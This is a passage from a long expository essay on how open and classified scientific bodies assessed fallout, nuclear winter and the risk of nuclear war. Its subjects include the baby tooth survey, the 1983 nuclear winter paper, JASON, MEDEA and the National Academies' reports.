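The two panels made fallout assessment public but not fully independent. Shields Warren, who chaired the Academy's pathology committee, had been the AEC's first director of biology and medicine and had supplied children's bones to Sunshine. He knew the data better than an outsider could, but he was judging a programme he had helped to run. Both panels also had to assume a rate of future testing, because governments kept their test plans secret.

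### The United Nations committee

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in December 1955. Fifteen governments, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Japan, India and Sweden, each sent a scientist. Warren represented the United States. The committee had no laboratories and could not demand information, so it relied on measurements that governments chose to submit. Its strength was that scientists from both sides of the Cold War had to agree on what those measurements meant.

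Its first report, in 1958, found that fallout added little to natural radiation but that even small doses probably caused genetic damage. The members could not agree on whether there was a dose below which radiation did not cause leukaemia. The Soviet delegation wanted the report to call for an immediate end to tests, but the majority refused because they regarded that as a political decision. The final text instead listed ending contamination from nuclear explosions among the steps that would benefit human health.

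In the United States, Congress had meanwhile held two weeks of hearings on the science of fallout. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man* (1957) describes the hearings as open. AEC scientists and their critics had to defend their numbers before the same committee.

### The St. Louis baby tooth survey

Milk teeth let researchers measure strontium in living children. The biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested the idea to Libby, who privately called it a good one in June 1957. Kalckar published his proposal the next year, and the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents in St. Louis, took it up. Milk teeth form before birth and in the first year or so of life, and children shed them from about the age of six, so each tooth records the strontium that mother and baby took in several years earlier. The survey's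 booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, called the teeth an "irreplaceable source of scientific information", since families would otherwise throw them away.

Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the collection. Volunteers gathered teeth through schools, churches, libraries, dentists and scout groups and catalogued them, and dental researchers at Washington University crushed them and measured the strontium. The volunteers collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year, according to the university's Becker Medical Library. None of this required a security clearance, but the government helped pay for it. The Public Health Service began funding a laboratory in 1959, and the laboratory began work in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

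Sources differ on the size of the final collection. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) give 320,000 teeth, while the library says almost 300,000 and describes all of them as analysed. But about 100,000 were never used, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. Even so, the survey included far more children than Sunshine had bodies, and they all came from one area, which made it easier to follow changes from year to year.

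Strontium levels rose and fell with the tests. The library reports a hundredfold increase between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports a fiftyfold increase between 1950 and 1963. Both increases started from very low levels, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the danger. The original survey did not follow the children's health, so it could not show whether anyone had become ill.

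### How much the science contributed to the test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Some popular accounts give the tooth survey much of the credit. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), published in The Appendix, claims that the survey "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign. Alvarez and Mangano claim more modestly that it played an important role in ratification. Their claim has some support, since Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented the results to the Senate.

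But the senators could not yet have seen the most striking results. A child born in 1963 would not start losing teeth until about 1969, so they could have seen figures only for children born up to about 1957. Those figures could show that strontium was rising, as Sunshine's bone samples and official milk tests had also shown.

Kulp credited Sunshine with providing the "scientific basis" for the treaty. But William Neuman, who ran an AEC-funded laboratory at Rochester, wrote in a 1973 letter that the AEC's biologists had been expected to persuade the public to accept fallout, and that the strain had nearly split their division before the treaty brought relief.

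When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he said it would ease tension with the Soviet Union, reduce fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit the arms race. Diplomatic historians tend to stress the reasons other than fallout. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the ban as part of a wider settlement intended to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis had also made both leaders more willing to reach an agreement, and the two sides had been deadlocked for years over inspections to detect underground explosions.

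Concern about fallout probably did more to make a partial ban worthwhile than to get the two governments to negotiate. Once they gave up on banning underground tests, the agreement did little to stop weapons development, but it removed most of the fallout. Its preamble lists ending radioactive contamination of the environment as one of its aims. The evidence supporting that aim came from both the secret programme and the open ones, and the public could read most of it by 1963.

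## Nuclear winter and the scientists outside government

The National Academy of Sciences left nuclear war out of its 1956 report on fallout, but by 1975 it was willing to assume a war in which the superpowers exploded 10,000 megatons. It estimated the fallout and the damage to the ozone layer but ignored the smoke from burning cities and forests.

In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a paper in *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, on the smoke that a nuclear war would produce. They estimated that forest fires lasting two months would spread 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half the Northern Hemisphere. Summer sunlight at noon would fall by a factor of between 2 and 150, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). That range runs from a dull day to near darkness. To narrow it, scientists had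 to learn more about fires, smoke and weather, and make assumptions about war plans that both superpowers kept secret.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which strong rising air carries sooty smoke upward. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so the smoke can keep rising into the stratosphere, where there is no rain and particles can stay for years.

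The fraction of the direct sunlight that gets through a layer of smoke is

e^(−τ)

where τ is the optical depth, a measure of how opaque the layer is. At an optical depth of 3.5, only about 3 per cent of the direct beam reaches the ground. Doubling the smoke leaves about 0.1 per cent, which makes little further difference because most of the light has already gone. Dust does less harm than soot because it mainly scatters light, and much of that light still comes down at an angle. Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983), in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, estimated that dust in the stratosphere would cut direct sunlight by about 60 per cent but total sunlight by only 15 per cent.

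With less sunlight, land cools within days, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall drops. Crops then get less warmth, light and water, and harvests could fail in countries that took no part in the war.

The amount of smoke is the product of five numbers: the area that burns, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the share of the burned fuel that becomes smoke, and the share of the smoke that rain does not quickly remove. An early calculation by the group that named nuclear winter assumed that 680,000 square kilometres of city would burn, with 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre. It also assumed that half the fuel would burn, 5 per cent of the burned fuel would become smoke, and rain would quickly remove a quarter of the smoke. These assumptions give about 380 million tonnes, close to the group's own figure of 350 million.

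Only the burned area depends directly on secret plans, which specify how many warheads each side would use, their power, their targets and the height at which they would explode. The US government had already published a handbook on the heat and blast from a given explosion. The remaining factors, from the contents of a city to the growth of wheat, are all subjects of open science.

### The 1983 paper

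Carl Sagan, the Cornell astronomer and television presenter, came to the question of nuclear winter through his work on planetary dust with James Pollack and Owen Brian Toon of NASA. They had calculated how much volcanic eruptions should cool the Earth, usually by a fraction of a degree, and the results agreed with measurements. They then joined Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, as Sagan (1983) recounts in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*. Thomas Ackerman was the fifth member of the group. The group worked outside war planning but had ties to government, since Turco worked for a defence contractor.

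*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), published in *Science*, covered wars of 100 to 25,000 megatons. In the baseline case of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of the targets were urban or industrial, and the fires produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke. A little over half came from ordinary city and suburban fires and about a third from wildfires. Temperatures in continental interiors fell by up to about 35°C, to a minimum of around −23°C. An attack of only 100 megatons, all on city centres, caused nearly as much cooling because the group assumed that city centres contained far more fuel. The choice of targets could therefore matter more than the total explosive power.

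Before publishing, the group took its results to a closed meeting of about 100 scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Physicists and atmospheric scientists reviewed the climate calculations, and biologists then considered how the predicted changes would affect plants, animals and people.

The public heard about nuclear winter before the journal paper appeared. Sagan's *Parade* article came out on 30 October, a conference in Washington opened the next day, and *Science* published the paper on 23 December. American troops had just invaded Grenada, and according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a publicist for the conference said that reporters came back from the island short of news and needed another story. While the paper was still in press, Sagan also wrote a policy article for *Foreign Affairs* that proposed cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their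 size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe.

Critics objected that the public heard a conclusion and a policy proposal almost eight weeks before most scientists could read the calculation. Edward Teller, who had asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, argued in *Nature* in 1984 that the science was too uncertain to support political demands. Sagan could answer that far more people had examined the work than the two or three referees a journal normally uses. But that review was private, so nobody outside it could check the work, and his proposal for disarmament made it easy to treat a dispute about smoke as a dispute about policy.

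### Livermore's internal study

Weapons scientists had meanwhile done their own check, which few people outside government knew about. A longer version of the paper had circulated privately for months, according to an account on Portside. The Livermore weapons laboratory finished a preliminary study on 15 August 1983, with a cover that barred anyone from citing it or distributing it outside the laboratory.

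Tarter and colleagues assumed a war of 5,300 megatons and about 6,300 warheads. They found that smoke could cut visible light over the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool land by 5 to 30°C, with the least cooling near the sea. They seriously doubted Turco's smoke estimate. Cities might hold half as much fuel as he assumed, the share that became smoke might be ten times lower, and firestorms seemed unlikely. The total could also be higher, for instance if more of the fuel burned. They settled on 150 million tonnes of smoke from cities, which they thought could be wrong by a factor of five or more, and still described their results as "in qualitative accord" with Turco's.

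This support was useful but only partly independent, because the laboratory had started from Turco's figures and adjusted them. Livermore's weapons analysts had designed the war scenario, and its total yield was within 6 per cent of the outside scientists' baseline. But Tarter's team noted that other studies were using similar scenarios. The analysts may have followed those studies, so the match is not strong evidence that open assumptions came close to secret ones.

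The result soon left the laboratory despite the ban on distribution. Michael MacCracken, one of the project's leaders, presented preliminary estimates at a conference in Sicily on 19–23 August, according to the published version of his paper, *Nuclear War* (1983). Still, the public argument that autumn would have gone differently if critics had known that a weapons laboratory had broadly agreed with Sagan.

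### The official and international replies

In early 1983, before the publicity about nuclear winter, the Defense Department asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the academies, to assess the atmospheric effects of nuclear war, according to the chairman's letter in the council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985).

The council's committee assumed that each side would use half its weapons, because the rest would be destroyed before launch, shot down, broken or held in reserve. It did not base this baseline scenario on a real war plan, but expected it to be within a factor of two of a general nuclear war. It presented the baseline as neither the most likely war nor the worst. In the scenario, 6,500 megatons were used, with 28 per cent of the weapons aimed at urban sites. The war produced 180 million tonnes of smoke and cooled land by 10 to 20°C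 within about three and a half weeks.

Across the committee's scenarios, the total yield varied by less than a factor of three, while the smoke ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes, a factor of more than 30. Most of that spread came from uncertainty about fuel and smoke that access to classified information would not have resolved.

The Reagan administration set up a research programme on nuclear winter across several agencies. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that studied weapons effects, sponsored much of the work. In public, officials presented the findings as consistent with existing policy. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress in 1985 that they only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and the administration said deterrence was already preventing it.

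Internal documents were often blunter. Declassified records at the National Security Archive include a Defense Nuclear Agency document that predicts "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 interagency study that projects severe disruption of food supplies. A 73-page report that Palomar Corporation, a consulting firm, wrote for the agency in 1985 warned that evacuating cities might not improve people's long-term chances of survival. The Los Angeles Times obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act and made it public in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. A December 1984 paper on the Soviet approach to nuclear winter stayed secret much longer. The government released a censored version in 2010 and a fuller one in 2019, after a request by Greenewald (2019), who posted both in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*. The government was protecting its intelligence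 about the Soviets and its policy advice far more than any atmospheric physics.

Scientists from many countries ran a third study through the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions. Because both Soviet and American researchers took part, SCOPE could not use either government's war plans and worked from published estimates of the arsenals. Turco and Ackerman, both from the 1983 group, wrote the volume on physical effects with Crutzen, MacCracken of Livermore, and others. Their cooling estimates were similar to the National Research Council's. The second volume, on ecology and farming, concluded that famine could kill more people than the explosions, many of them in countries far from the fighting.

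### Objections to the hypothesis

The 1983 model was one-dimensional. It simulated a single column of air over land or sea, with sunlight averaged over the year, so it left out seasons and the winds that carry ocean warmth inland. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that three-dimensional models gave much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. The 1983 group replied in *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) that it had offered the original figures as first-order estimates, and that the newer models still cooled northern land by an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer, with freezing temperatures in places, which would be enough to damage crops.

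The 1991 oil well fires in Kuwait were an unplanned test of how high smoke from large fires rises. Sagan and Turco had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere, as Sagan later admitted in *The Demon-Haunted World*. Separate wells release their heat over a wide area, so they are a poor substitute for a burning city. Large wildfires have since sent smoke into the lower stratosphere, so it is possible for smoke to rise that high, but the wildfires don't show how often a bombed city would have the same effect.

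The current dispute is about smaller wars. In 2007 Toon, Turco, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others modelled 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons exploding over cities in India and Pakistan. In their model, 5 million tonnes of soot entered the upper atmosphere, cooling the world by up to 1.25°C and cutting rainfall by about 10 per cent. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a similar war with a detailed fire model, basing the fuel on a generic American suburb. Only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and the effect on climate was too small to distinguish from normal variation. But when Reisner's team started with 5 million tonnes in the stratosphere, they got cooling of about 2°C.

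The two groups agree fairly well on what a given amount of soot does to the climate. They disagree about how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which depends on how much fuel a South Asian city contains and how hot it burns. An American suburb seems a doubtful stand-in for a South Asian city, but nobody has good measurements of the fuel in those cities either.

### The 2025 report and its classified phase

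In the *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021), Congress required the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, to commission a new study from the National Academies. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had to supply the information the academies needed, including on war scenarios. The report had to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and was due within 18 months. It came out in June 2025, almost three years late.

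The National Academies divided the work into two phases, much as they did in a separate study of methods for analysing nuclear risk. In phase one, only committee members with clearances examined how modellers estimate the particles that explosions and fires release. This phase was to produce a classified report and an unclassified summary without specific scenarios. The full committee of 15 then wrote the public report in phase two. The committee included Katherine Lundquist of Livermore and Nicole Lovenduski, an oceanographer who had published with Toon and Robock. The academies list only the final report on the project's page, so outside scientists cannot compare the public findings with what the cleared members learned.

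For the public report, the committee built four scenarios from open estimates of stockpiles, again mostly assuming that countries would use about half their weapons.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to cities | Approximate yield on those urban targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 88 megatons |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 84 megatons |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 0.4 megatons |
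| A single demonstration shot | 1 | 0 | None |

The last column is the number of warheads multiplied by the rounded yields that the National Academies assigned to them. The committee gave no probability for any scenario and did not calculate the smoke or cooling each would produce. It also left out radioactive fallout, as the law had directed.

The National Academies' findings are mostly about gaps in scientists' knowledge, including poor data on the fuel in cities, how rubble burns, how much soot the fires release and how quickly rain removes it. The National Academies found that uncertainty was greatest in the steps involving fire and emissions and in those involving human behaviour, and that it accumulates from one step to the next. They recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

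According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the academies urged researchers at the launch to focus more on the "realm of possible outcomes" and less on extreme cases. Arsenals have shrunk by roughly 80 per cent since 1985, so this advice is reasonable for choosing a baseline, but it is less suitable for a catastrophic risk assessment, where an unlikely extreme can account for much of the expected harm. The committee also wanted the NNSA to convene experts to write better scenarios, which would let the agency responsible for the weapons set one of the most important assumptions about their effects. Four months later, the headline of Ross (2025), *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, still described scientists as divided.

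### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War on 24 December 2024. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution for a group of 48 countries. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, counts 144 states in favour, including China and eight members of NATO. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, and that the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained.

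The panel is to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scales, from the first days to several decades later. Unlike the academies' committee, it has to cover radiation. The United Nations noted that the last UN study of this breadth dates from 1988. The secretary-general appointed the panel's 21 members, whereas governments choose the scientists on UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee. The panel includes the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto and its deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a Japanese physician who survived the bombing of Nagasaki.

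The panel has seven working groups reviewing existing research and planned to meet every three months (Jiji Press, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*). It consulted governments and outside experts in New York on 30 April 2026, during the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had a session scheduled in Geneva for September 2026 (UNODA, *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). Its report is due in 2027.

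The panel will probably have to assume its scenarios as well, since three nuclear powers opposed its creation and none is likely to give it a war plan. At the launch, Tomonaga, the deputy chair, told reporters that he hoped to show "through the power of science" that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. The academies could not establish anything so definite, and his announcing the conclusion in advance will make it harder for the panel to persuade the governments that voted against it.

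### What an assumed war can replace

Outsiders can reconstruct a good deal of a secret plan. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used public information about Russian bases to approximate one of the main US attack options. Its *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* arrived at 1,124 to 1,289 warheads and about 300 megatons. Nobody without a clearance can say how close that is to the real plan, but anyone can change the target list and rerun the calculation.

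For a very large war, this is probably good enough. If the smoke is thick enough to block most sunlight, a somewhat different target list will not change the outcome much, and an error of a factor of two in the number of warheads is small compared with the uncertainty about smoke. Frankel and colleagues (2015), at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, thought that no one would be able to fully assess a nuclear conflict for the foreseeable future. Better access to war plans would not have changed that.

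The amount of smoke from a smaller war depends much more on the targeting plan. In the academies' scenarios, the war with China involves a fifth as many warheads as the war with Russia but puts almost the same explosive power on or near cities. If the burned area is roughly proportional to yield, the two wars could produce similar amounts of urban smoke. That result comes almost entirely from the committee's assumption that 45 per cent of the warheads in the war with China would fall on urban targets, compared with 20 per cent in the war with Russia, and only military planners know whether those shares are realistic.

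Assumed scenarios also cannot show how likely any of these wars is, or whether a real change in targeting would reduce the danger of famine. A government could answer the targeting question by running its actual plan through the published fire and climate models. It could then release the range of smoke totals without the targets, which is close to what the academies intended for the unclassified summary of phase one.

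## Academic scientists with security clearances

Scientists without access to war plans could study nuclear winter by assuming a war scenario. The US government has also given some university scientists clearances so that they can read secret evidence themselves. It has done this through JASON, a standing group of mostly academic advisers; through MEDEA, which let environmental scientists use spy-satellite pictures; and through committees of the National Academies. These scientists could find errors that their uncleared colleagues could not, but those colleagues then had to take much of the result on trust.

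### How JASON works

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, about 20 physicists, most of them theorists, formed JASON in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, took the name from the Greek myth, as Finkbeiner explains in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011). By 2011 the group had 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances, and only half were physicists.

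Agencies usually choose their own advisers, but JASON picks its own members. According to *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in SNAC's directory of archives, a steering committee decides who joins, and members can stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) argues that this practice prevents officials from filling the group with political allies, as the Trump administration had done with another Pentagon board.

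JASON's members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. Five to ten government agencies send them questions, which have to be specific enough to answer with equations and physical principles. The group does not advise on policy, and its members doubt they can do useful social science, though agencies sometimes ask for help understanding terrorists. This limits what the group can say about risk, since the likelihood of an attack depends largely on what people intend.

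Members can also pursue their own ideas. In 1967 Dyson, Gomer and two other members examined whether small nuclear weapons would help the United States in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side acquired some. Outsiders could not read the study until the Nautilus Institute, a research group in California, obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act and published it in 2003.

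Finkbeiner reported in 2011 that between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified, while the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a public list of studies, puts the unclassified share at about half.

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

JASON's influence is hard to trace because the group does not formally track what happens to its studies, and most of them go into secret programmes. Its work on nuclear testing is the main exception. In 1995 the Clinton administration was deciding whether to accept a treaty that banned even very small nuclear tests. It needed to know whether American warheads would stay reliable without them.

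Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led the study. His group included weapon designers from the national laboratories and could examine the secret test records. It published a short summary of its conclusions in August 1995, but the full report stayed classified.

Drell's group concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its existing stockpile because it had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. The group also considered what small tests would add. A modern warhead starts with a fission explosion, which a little fusing gas strengthens, or "boosts", until it is powerful enough to set off the main stage. A test of about 500 tons could show whether boosting had begun, but such tests would support long-term confidence only if the United States continued them indefinitely. The group thought that careful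 inspection of ageing weapons and wider performance margins could maintain confidence under a permanent ban, as long as the treaty let a country withdraw to protect its supreme national interests.

Days later, President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on tests of any size. Finkbeiner credits the study with allowing Clinton's administration to sign the treaty. Outside physicists could follow the published argument about boosting but could not inspect the test records behind the claim of high confidence. The weapon designers' participation made the result harder for the laboratories to dismiss, but it also made the study less independent of them.

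JASON was much less confident when it had no test record. In *Rare Events*, a public report from 2009, it considered whether the Pentagon could use models to anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. It found no credible way to do so, because nobody can validate a model of events that have never happened. It recommended modelling smaller parts of the problem that could be tested. Clearances could not have helped much, because the missing data did not exist in classified records either.

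### Threats to JASON's contract

JASON depends on government money and has twice nearly lost its place as a government adviser. Around 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and managed the contract through which other agencies hired it, told the group to accept three new members. JASON replied that the three did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. A more senior Pentagon office then found JASON new money. Finkbeiner thinks the group's advice is worth having because it is willing to give up a sponsor, though JASON survived only because another part of the same department wanted it to.

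In 2019 the Pentagon dropped JASON again, offering a contract for a single study without the arrangement that let other agencies commission their own. One official told the Federation of American Scientists that they did not know why, and the Pentagon's research office refused to discuss it. The Department of Energy and Congress intervened, and the contract later returned to the Defense Department. JASON kept it after another competition in December 2020. The newest studies on the Federation of American Scientists' public list are from January 2022, so the list does not show whether the group still had the contract in 2026.

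### MEDEA and the spy-satellite archive

U.S. satellites built to watch Soviet missile sites had also photographed forests, glaciers and sea ice for three decades. In 1992, at the urging of Senator Al Gore, the CIA gave several dozen environmental scientists security clearances so they could judge whether the pictures would be useful for research. The group became known as MEDEA.

The oldest images were the easiest to release because they came from satellites that had long since been replaced, so they revealed little about current equipment. In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the government to open an archive of more than 860,000 pictures that its first spy satellites had taken between 1960 and 1972. The archive gave scientists a record of the Earth's surface from before most civilian satellites were launched.

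Recent images were more sensitive because their sharpness would show a rival how much the satellites could see. For Arctic sea ice, the scientists and intelligence agencies found a way round this:

1. In 1999 MEDEA's scientists asked the agencies to photograph four Arctic sites every summer. The agencies added two more in 2005.
2. The agencies stored the originals in a classified archive, where they held them "in trust" for eventual release, according to National Academies' *Scientific Value of Arctic Sea Ice Imagery Derived Products*.
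3. MEDEA's later procedures allowed the government to make copies with less detail. In these copies the smallest visible feature was about a metre across, which was coarse enough for officials to treat them as unclassified.
4. A committee of the National Research Council assessed the copies and recommended in July 2009 that the government release them.
5. The US Geological Survey put a selection online soon afterwards, as ARCUS, a consortium for Arctic research, reported.

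The quick release surprised scientists who wanted the images. One of them, Markus, told Insurance Journal (*U.S. Unveils ‘Spy Images’ of Arctic Ice in Rare Move*, 2009) that he had expected to wait months after the committee's report. The images showed pools of meltwater, which are small but together cover about 30 per cent of the Arctic. The pools are darker than ice, so they absorb more sunlight and speed up melting. Markus said that models already reproduced the overall extent of the ice well but lacked the data to represent some of these smaller processes. Scientific American's *Arctic Intelligence* later reported that more than a thousand images had been declassified.

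Any scientist could now measure the pools in the public copies and dispute someone else's figures. MEDEA could release these copies because the secret was how much detail the satellite could capture, and blurring the images concealed that. Uncleared readers of JASON's 1995 summary could not check its figures in this way, because the evidence was in the test records, which were themselves secret.

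Scientists' access also depended on who was in power. The Bush administration closed MEDEA around 2001. By early 2009 the CIA had a MEDEA programme again and was asking the US Geological Survey for new work on sea ice, according to the Survey's *Documenting Arctic Sea Ice Dynamics with Global Fiducials Program Imagery*. The satellites photographed the fixed Arctic sites until 2014. The CIA ended MEDEA in 2015, saying that its projects were complete.

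### The academies' study of nuclear risk

The Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman later studied the risk of nuclear war and proposed that several scientific and engineering bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence can be expected to fail. According to Johns Hopkins APL, his proposal led to a study that Congress ordered in 2019. The National Academies ran the study with Defense Department funding. Their committee examined methods for estimating the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, but it was not asked to produce the estimate Hellman wanted.

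In the first phase, the committee used only public information. It started from Kaplan and Garrick's three questions of risk assessment and added a fourth, about the period in which an event might happen. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes seven classes of events that could lead to nuclear war, including accidents, unauthorised launches and false information.

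An analyst can estimate the probability of one path to war by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(nuclear use) = P(crisis) × P(fighting, given a crisis) × P(nuclear use, given fighting)

If the three figures are 10, 20 and 5 per cent a year, their product is 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would come mostly from expert judgement. If each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The analyst would also have to add up all the other paths.

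Nuclear wars and attempts at nuclear terrorism have been so rare that the committee found little direct evidence for any of these probabilities. Scouras (2019) similarly noted in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that published estimates rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. The National Academies thought that comparing risks may be more useful to a decision maker than stating their absolute size. It is easier to judge which of two policies makes an accidental launch less likely than to say how likely the launch is. Like JASON in 2009, they also saw more value in narrow questions, such as whether a detector at a border crossing will pick up a given amount of radiation.

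### What secret access added, and what the public could read

For the second phase, the committee's 12 members held classified meetings over seven months, including visits to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. Three members of the first committee, among them Paul Slovic, a leading researcher on how people perceive risk, could not serve on the second and helped as unpaid consultants instead.

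The committee members could see information only up to the Secret level. They also did not receive several important documents at that level, including the classified versions of the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Nuclear Posture Review. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) acknowledges that critical information may exist at higher levels. These limits on access were serious because part of the committee's task was to examine the assumptions behind American nuclear strategy.

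The academies had planned a classified report with an unclassified summary. The full text turned out to contain controlled unclassified information, so they published an abridged version in 2023 and a longer but still incomplete one in 2024.

| | 2023 public version | 2024 public version |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 5 | 9 |
| Conclusions | 4 | 8 |
| Recommendations | 0 | 1 |

The additions included tables of which agencies used which methods. The National Academies also restored their conclusion that officials often guide nuclear policy by personal judgement informed by intelligence, or by considering only the worst or most likely case. They restored a further conclusion that the government lacked the ability to analyse how a failure of its wider deterrence strategy could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. None of this describes a weapon or a target. A sponsor might prefer to keep such criticism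 quiet, though that does not prove anyone withheld it for that reason.

The committee also found a structural gap that outsiders would have had difficulty documenting. Intelligence agencies assess foreign threats, but oversight rules generally keep them from analysing how an adversary would react to American plans, even though the risk of nuclear war depends on both sides' choices. Strategic Command assesses the risk that deterrence will fail, but focuses on military objectives. The National Academies suggested that the National Security Advisor coordinate a permanent group from across the government, with outside experts, to develop scenarios and estimate their consequences.

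This is useful knowledge about how the government thinks, and the committee needed access to get it. But secret evidence did not make the probability of war much easier to estimate. After seven months of briefings, the committee found no reason to change any conclusion from its unclassified first phase.

### The costs of clearance

A scientist who has read classified evidence has to keep it out of later publications and may have to submit manuscripts for review, even those based on open sources. This can keep a good critic out of public debate. If someone publishes a wrong figure, a cleared scientist may be unable to correct it without revealing the right one.

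Clearances also exclude most foreign experts. Peter Schiffer and Frederick Chang note in *Academia's Openness Could Strengthen its Partnerships With the Intelligence Community* (Issues in Science and Technology) that university researchers who are foreign nationals can almost never get a clearance, and often cannot work with export-controlled technology either. They favour keeping as much joint research as possible unclassified. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch scientist working in West Germany, helped start the study of nuclear winter, and an assessment limited to people with American clearances would almost certainly have excluded him.

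People with security clearances do not all see the same evidence. Pfaff and Ripley (2024) report in *Unveiling Public Safety* that some intelligence agencies prefer to publish finished assessments only on Top Secret systems, which partners with Secret clearances cannot access. An academic committee with Secret clearances may therefore miss the most relevant analysis without knowing it exists.

The sponsor partly controls the questions, the money and the documents. JASON reduces its dependence on sponsors by working for several agencies and choosing its own members, but it cannot investigate a secret programme that no agency will show it. The academies also appoint their own committees, but these still had to work without documents directly relevant to their task.

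Readers without clearances can check little of this work. The National Academies support many of their statements about government practice by citing closed briefings, such as one at the Pentagon in August 2022, so readers can learn who spoke but not what they said. JASON's members speculate that they have saved the government billions of dollars by stopping technologies that would not work. They may well be right, but most of the studies that could support the figure are secret.

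### Peer review inside classified work

Defenders of these arrangements reply that scientists can review secret work properly if enough of the reviewers are independent. Jill Trewhella, who had worked at Los Alamos, made a version of this argument at a workshop described in the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005). She wanted scientists in secret programmes to also compete for grants and publish in the open, so that the wider community could test their basic ideas before the scientists applied them to classified problems. Secret work would then need effective review at each level of access.

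In an assessment of nuclear winter, cleared reviewers would have to check only the war plan and how the analysts entered it into the model, because outsiders can test the rest. Open review is much less useful for an estimate based mainly on secret intelligence or on the judgement of the people who read it.

JASON provides the stronger evidence that cleared reviewers can reject a bad idea. The army wanted an electric gun that fired projectiles along metal rails. JASON found that it could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but that making it small enough for a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving the group an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. An agency's own advisers might have recommended more research instead. But JASON could base its rejection on physics,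 and reviewers have no comparably firm basis for rejecting a forecast of nuclear war.

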